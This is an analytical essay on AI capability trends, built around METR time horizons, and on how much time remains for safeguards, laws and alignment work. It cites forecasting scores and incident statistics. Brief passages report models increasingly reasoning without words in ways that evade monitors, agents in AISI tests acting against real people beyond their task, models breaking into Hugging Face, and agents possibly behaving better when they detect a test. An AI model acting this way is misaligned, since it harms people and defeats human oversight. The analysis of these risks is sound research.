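The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which now matter most. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set had no valid human timing, so METR used an expert's estimate. Among the longest tasks, only 5 of 31 had measured times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis could not test whether METR happened to recruit stronger people for harder tasks. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short and horizons have grown faster than the chart suggests.

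The choice of tasks affects the estimate more. When METR revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be noise, and it doesn't show that AI progress sped up.

Equal steps on the chart also don't represent equal improvements. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 took much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does. This objection also applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's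 Claude Fable 5.1, but nobody can say how much ability two points represent.

The most serious objection is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how well the company's agents do actual research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. By that measure, the 50% horizon inside OpenAI is around two to four hours, a tenth or less of a working week. Results varied by type of task: the agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

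If real work improves as fast as the benchmark, a tenfold gap is a delay of 12 months and a twentyfold gap is a delay of 16. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80% reliability the best model's horizon in September was 26.7 hours on METR's scale but only about 12 minutes in OpenAI's own work. That 133-fold gap would be a delay of about two years. Naam also finds that the horizon in OpenAI's work grew more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts, which would mean the delay is getting longer. The comparison is rough, because Naam converts scores from the Epoch index into METR's units, and some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible.

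On METR's new tasks, models designed no AI evaluations that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies can train a model by trial and error when a program can check the answer, but this is much harder when only an experienced person can judge the work, as in choosing what to research next.

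### From a doubling time to a window

Suppose that a horizon of 160 hours, about a month's work, were a point of no return for some protective measure. If the horizon is h now, the threshold is H and the doubling time is D, then

time left = D × log₂(H/h)

Going from 16 hours to 160 takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 doublings. That is 23 months at seven months each and 13 months at four. Subtracting some real lead times gives these windows:

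| Measure | Lead time | Window at 7 months per doubling | Window at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter security for the UK AI Security Institute's tests, 2026 | about 2 months | 21 months | 11 months |
| California's law on frontier AI, from bill to taking effect | 12 months | 11 months | 1 month |
| New York's equivalent | 22 months | 1 month | −9 months |
| Pandemic Agreement, from decision to adoption | 41 months | −18 months | −28 months |
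| EU AI Act, from proposal to first bans | 45 months | −22 months | −32 months |
| Training on human feedback, from paper to main product | 55 months | −32 months | −42 months |

The last row is a safety method. Paul Christiano and colleagues published a way to train AI on human preferences in June 2017, and OpenAI made a language model trained that way its default in January 2022. Nobody was treating it as an emergency, so a determined effort might be much quicker. But California's 12 months understate the lead time, which was almost two years counting from the introduction of a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

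Newer AI laws have taken less time than the EU's, but they also require less, mainly published safety plans and incident reports. A shorter doubling time affects the slow measures most. It still leaves plenty of time to secure a laboratory, but a New York law that would otherwise have come in time would be nine months late.

The starting point has already moved to a working week, and 160 hours is only two doublings from there. The horizon would reach 160 hours in the middle of 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in January 2028 if each takes seven. If the horizon measurement is off by a factor of 2.3, the earlier date would shift by about four months. The choice of threshold matters more, since raising it tenfold would delay that date by a year.

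### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

These dates assume a steady doubling time, which may be wrong if AI now helps to build better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal data at Anthropic. It found that capabilities had been advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. They thought AI had probably caused most of it but had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

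Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. Mowshowitz concedes that the data for public models alone fit a single jump in the spring of 2026, with the same pace before and after. The acceleration appears in the data for unreleased models.

If each doubling of the horizon is faster than the last, distant thresholds arrive much sooner, but near ones only slightly sooner. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Two doublings then take 6.8 months instead of 7.2, and ten take 23 months instead of 36. In this model the horizon would become infinite after 36 months, which mainly shows that some bottleneck must eventually slow its growth. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extrapolates in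 a similar way and gets superintelligence within a year, but calls the extrapolation naive. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, although its analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

### Capability and danger

Nobody has shown that AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work. Climate scientists, by contrast, have physical models of the point at which an ice sheet tips, though the estimates range widely. For AI, the dangerous level depends on the harm in question, what the system can reach, and whether it or its user aims to do damage. The models that broke into Hugging Face in the summer did so long before horizons reached a month. A model with a one-year horizon might do no harm if it were well aligned and had no access to anything important.

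Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold called "dramatic acceleration", which the company defines as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. Crossing it shortens the time to every danger, but because the threshold measures only speed, it doesn't show how much more progress would bring any of them about.

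The time left can't be estimated from a trend in capability alone, because safeguards change too. Suppose safeguards can withstand agents with ten times today's horizon, and horizons double every four months. The margin then lasts 13 months if the safeguards never change, 27 months if their strength doubles every eight months, and nine months if it halves every eight months.

Some safeguards have clearly improved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced systems for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The time its testers needed to find a general way around the safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system still had some weakness, and protection varied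 between companies. These safeguards mostly stop people from misusing a model and do less to stop a model from misbehaving on its own.

The trend in monitoring is worse. Companies commonly have one AI monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* described how this oversight could degrade. AISI then tracked the properties this oversight depends on as it tested new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

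This is better evidence of a narrowing window than any survey of experts because it directly concerns a safety measure. Reading a model's reasoning works only while the model still does its important thinking in words. Companies can preserve the method by training their models to keep doing so, but if models learn to think without words, adding more monitors of the same kind won't restore it. However, the institute has followed these properties for only about seven months, and companies could still change how they train their models.

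### AI that works on alignment

The lead time of a safety method could also shrink. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. It aims for a full automated researcher by March 2028 and hopes to use it for safety research as well. (OpenAI's November figures suggest that the intern still needs a good deal of direction.)

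*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reports that AI agents at Anthropic reduced all ten of the measurable faults they worked on in small models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But choosing what to work on is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety proposals, over 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. METR found the same weakness in judgement.

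If AI doubled the speed of both capability and alignment research, researchers would do the same amount of safety work before any given capability threshold, in half the time. But governments would have half as long to pass a law, and faster research wouldn't speed up legislatures. In practice, alignment research may speed up less than capability research because so much of it depends on judgement. OpenAI found in November that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks described as safety research, and about 16% when the same kind of task was described as capabilities research.

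Estimates of the value of extra time vary widely. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that superintelligence built that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. By that estimate, Amodei's extra year or two would lower the risk by only one or two points. But McAleese also expects alignment research to become more relevant as the systems it studies become more like the dangerous ones, which would make a year of it worth more now than in 2022.

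### Chips, power and money

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than it was. Epoch AI (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Memory is scarce, and the market researcher IDC says AI orders and supply agreements take about half of the available capacity, as Android Authority reports. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030, but says slow grid connections and shortages of memory and power equipment limit their growth.

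If such limits pushed the doubling time of horizons from 3.6 months back to seven, going from a working week to a month would take 14 months instead of seven. That would leave just enough time for a law like California's, which would otherwise take effect five months too late. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a large share of computing. METR's November figure shows no sign of this yet. Horizons have grown faster in the years when chip supply slowed, because better methods and a shift towards reinforcement learning compensated.

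An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, partly because investors worried about financing and returns, according to 24/7 Wall St. Share prices reflect expected profits, and AI could be dangerous without being profitable. The fall also doesn't remove any chips already running. It would lengthen the window if it led companies to cancel data centres, but that would take a year or more to affect new models, and by then horizons would already have grown tenfold on the faster trend.

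### How much slow adoption helps

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* questions whether progress in laboratories sets the pace of change. It separates inventing methods from building useful products, and both from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Each step has its own delays. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange whole buildings designed around one steam engine. Regulation and the need for reliability slow adoption further in medicine and other risky fields. The paper also distinguishes intelligence from power, arguing that a system becomes dangerous through the control people give it, and that people can decide how much to give.

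The gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's daily work supports them, as does the weakness in judgement, which Newsroom America reports didn't surprise Kapoor. If a model fails one task in five, someone has to check all its work, and the checking soon limits how much gets done.

Revenue figures from 2026 suggest that AI is being adopted faster than electricity was, although spending on AI is not the same as a reorganised economy. Superforecasters had expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and it was already at $100 billion in July. Adoption is fastest inside the AI companies, where researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. Those companies also face few of the obstacles that slow adoption in a hospital. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore leaves little extra time if the danger begins with AI that improves AI,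 but there may be decades left if it begins when banks, armies and power grids depend on AI.

### How forecasts have fared

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts estimated various dangers and tried to persuade one another. Their estimates of AI catastrophe by 2030 were very low, in contrast with those of the 272 experts in the MIT-led survey. The participants also answered short-term questions, which the institute has since scored. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

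The experts gave this result an 8.6% chance and the other group gave it 2.3%, so it favours the experts by a factor of nearly four, but both groups were badly surprised. Both also underestimated progress on other AI benchmarks. They overestimated how fast some climate technologies would advance, so they weren't biased towards caution in general. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

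*AI wasn't overhyped* (Todd, 2026) scored a later set of forecasts covering 18 months. Almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst and AI experts did somewhat better, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecast, bullish at the time, was that models would score 32% on the hard mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. Cotra's median forecast for the longest METR horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. The November figure was about a working week, or roughly 40 hours.

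These scores mostly concern benchmarks and revenue. Naam makes the opposite complaint about forecasts of work inside companies, saying that influential ones predicted far too much. Both can be true, so scoring only one kind of question would give a misleading picture of forecasters in general.

Being wrong about capabilities doesn't automatically mean being wrong about catastrophe. It helps to split the estimate:

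P(catastrophe) = P(dangerous capability arrives) × P(catastrophe if it arrives)

Suppose a forecaster in 2022 gave a 5% chance that a dangerous capability would arrive by 2030 and a 4% chance of catastrophe if it did, or 0.2% overall. If the forecaster now thinks its arrival is 50% likely and changes nothing else, the overall estimate rises to 2%. But some of the abilities that seemed dangerous in 2022 have arrived without a disaster. If that lowers the chance of catastrophe given arrival from 4% to 1%, the overall estimate is 0.5%. The estimate should almost certainly go up, but by a smaller factor than the capability forecast. In the tournament, people who did better on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction, so accuracy to date gives no reason to prefer the pessimists or the optimists.

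### Incidents in place of a base rate

There has been no AI catastrophe, and capable agents are only a couple of years old. Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance of a catastrophe in the year after two quiet ones, but that figure reflects the rule's starting assumption rather than anything about AI. McAleese adds a reason why even a long quiet period might not help estimate the risk. Asteroid strikes are what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a state risk, which accumulates for as long as people are exposed to it. The creation of superintelligence would be a step risk, concentrated in one transition, so quiet years beforehand are hardly evidence about what happens during it.

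Smaller incidents are the best available substitute. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), this was one of several such incidents in the sector. The institute paused its riskiest tests until it had restricted internet access and begun monitoring them in real time.

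With data on enough incidents of different sizes, researchers could extrapolate to larger ones, as Marani and colleagues did with epidemics. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents a year that do at least $1 million of damage. A $100 billion catastrophe is larger by five factors of ten. If incidents become five times rarer with each tenfold increase in damage, as with epidemics, the expected rate of such a catastrophe is 3.2% a year. If they become ten times rarer, the rate is 0.1%. A few years of careful records could show which ratio is closer to the truth, at least for accidents that grow out of ordinary misbehaviour, but would reveal much less about a step risk.

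The number of incidents also has to be compared with how much work agents do. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If incidents doubled in that time, agents became less than half as likely to cause one per hour of work, while the public faced twice as many. The rate is useful for judging whether safeguards are improving, and the total for judging the hazard. Companies know how much their agents work and how often they misbehave, but mostly don't publish this information, and the new state laws require them to report only the most serious cases.

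A testing institute can partly avoid this problem by running the same scenario on every new model. If an agent stays within its task in all of 1,000 runs, the institute can be 95% confident that the agent strays less than 0.3% of the time in that scenario, provided it doesn't behave better because it detects the test. Ten million similar jobs a year could still produce up to 30,000 incidents.
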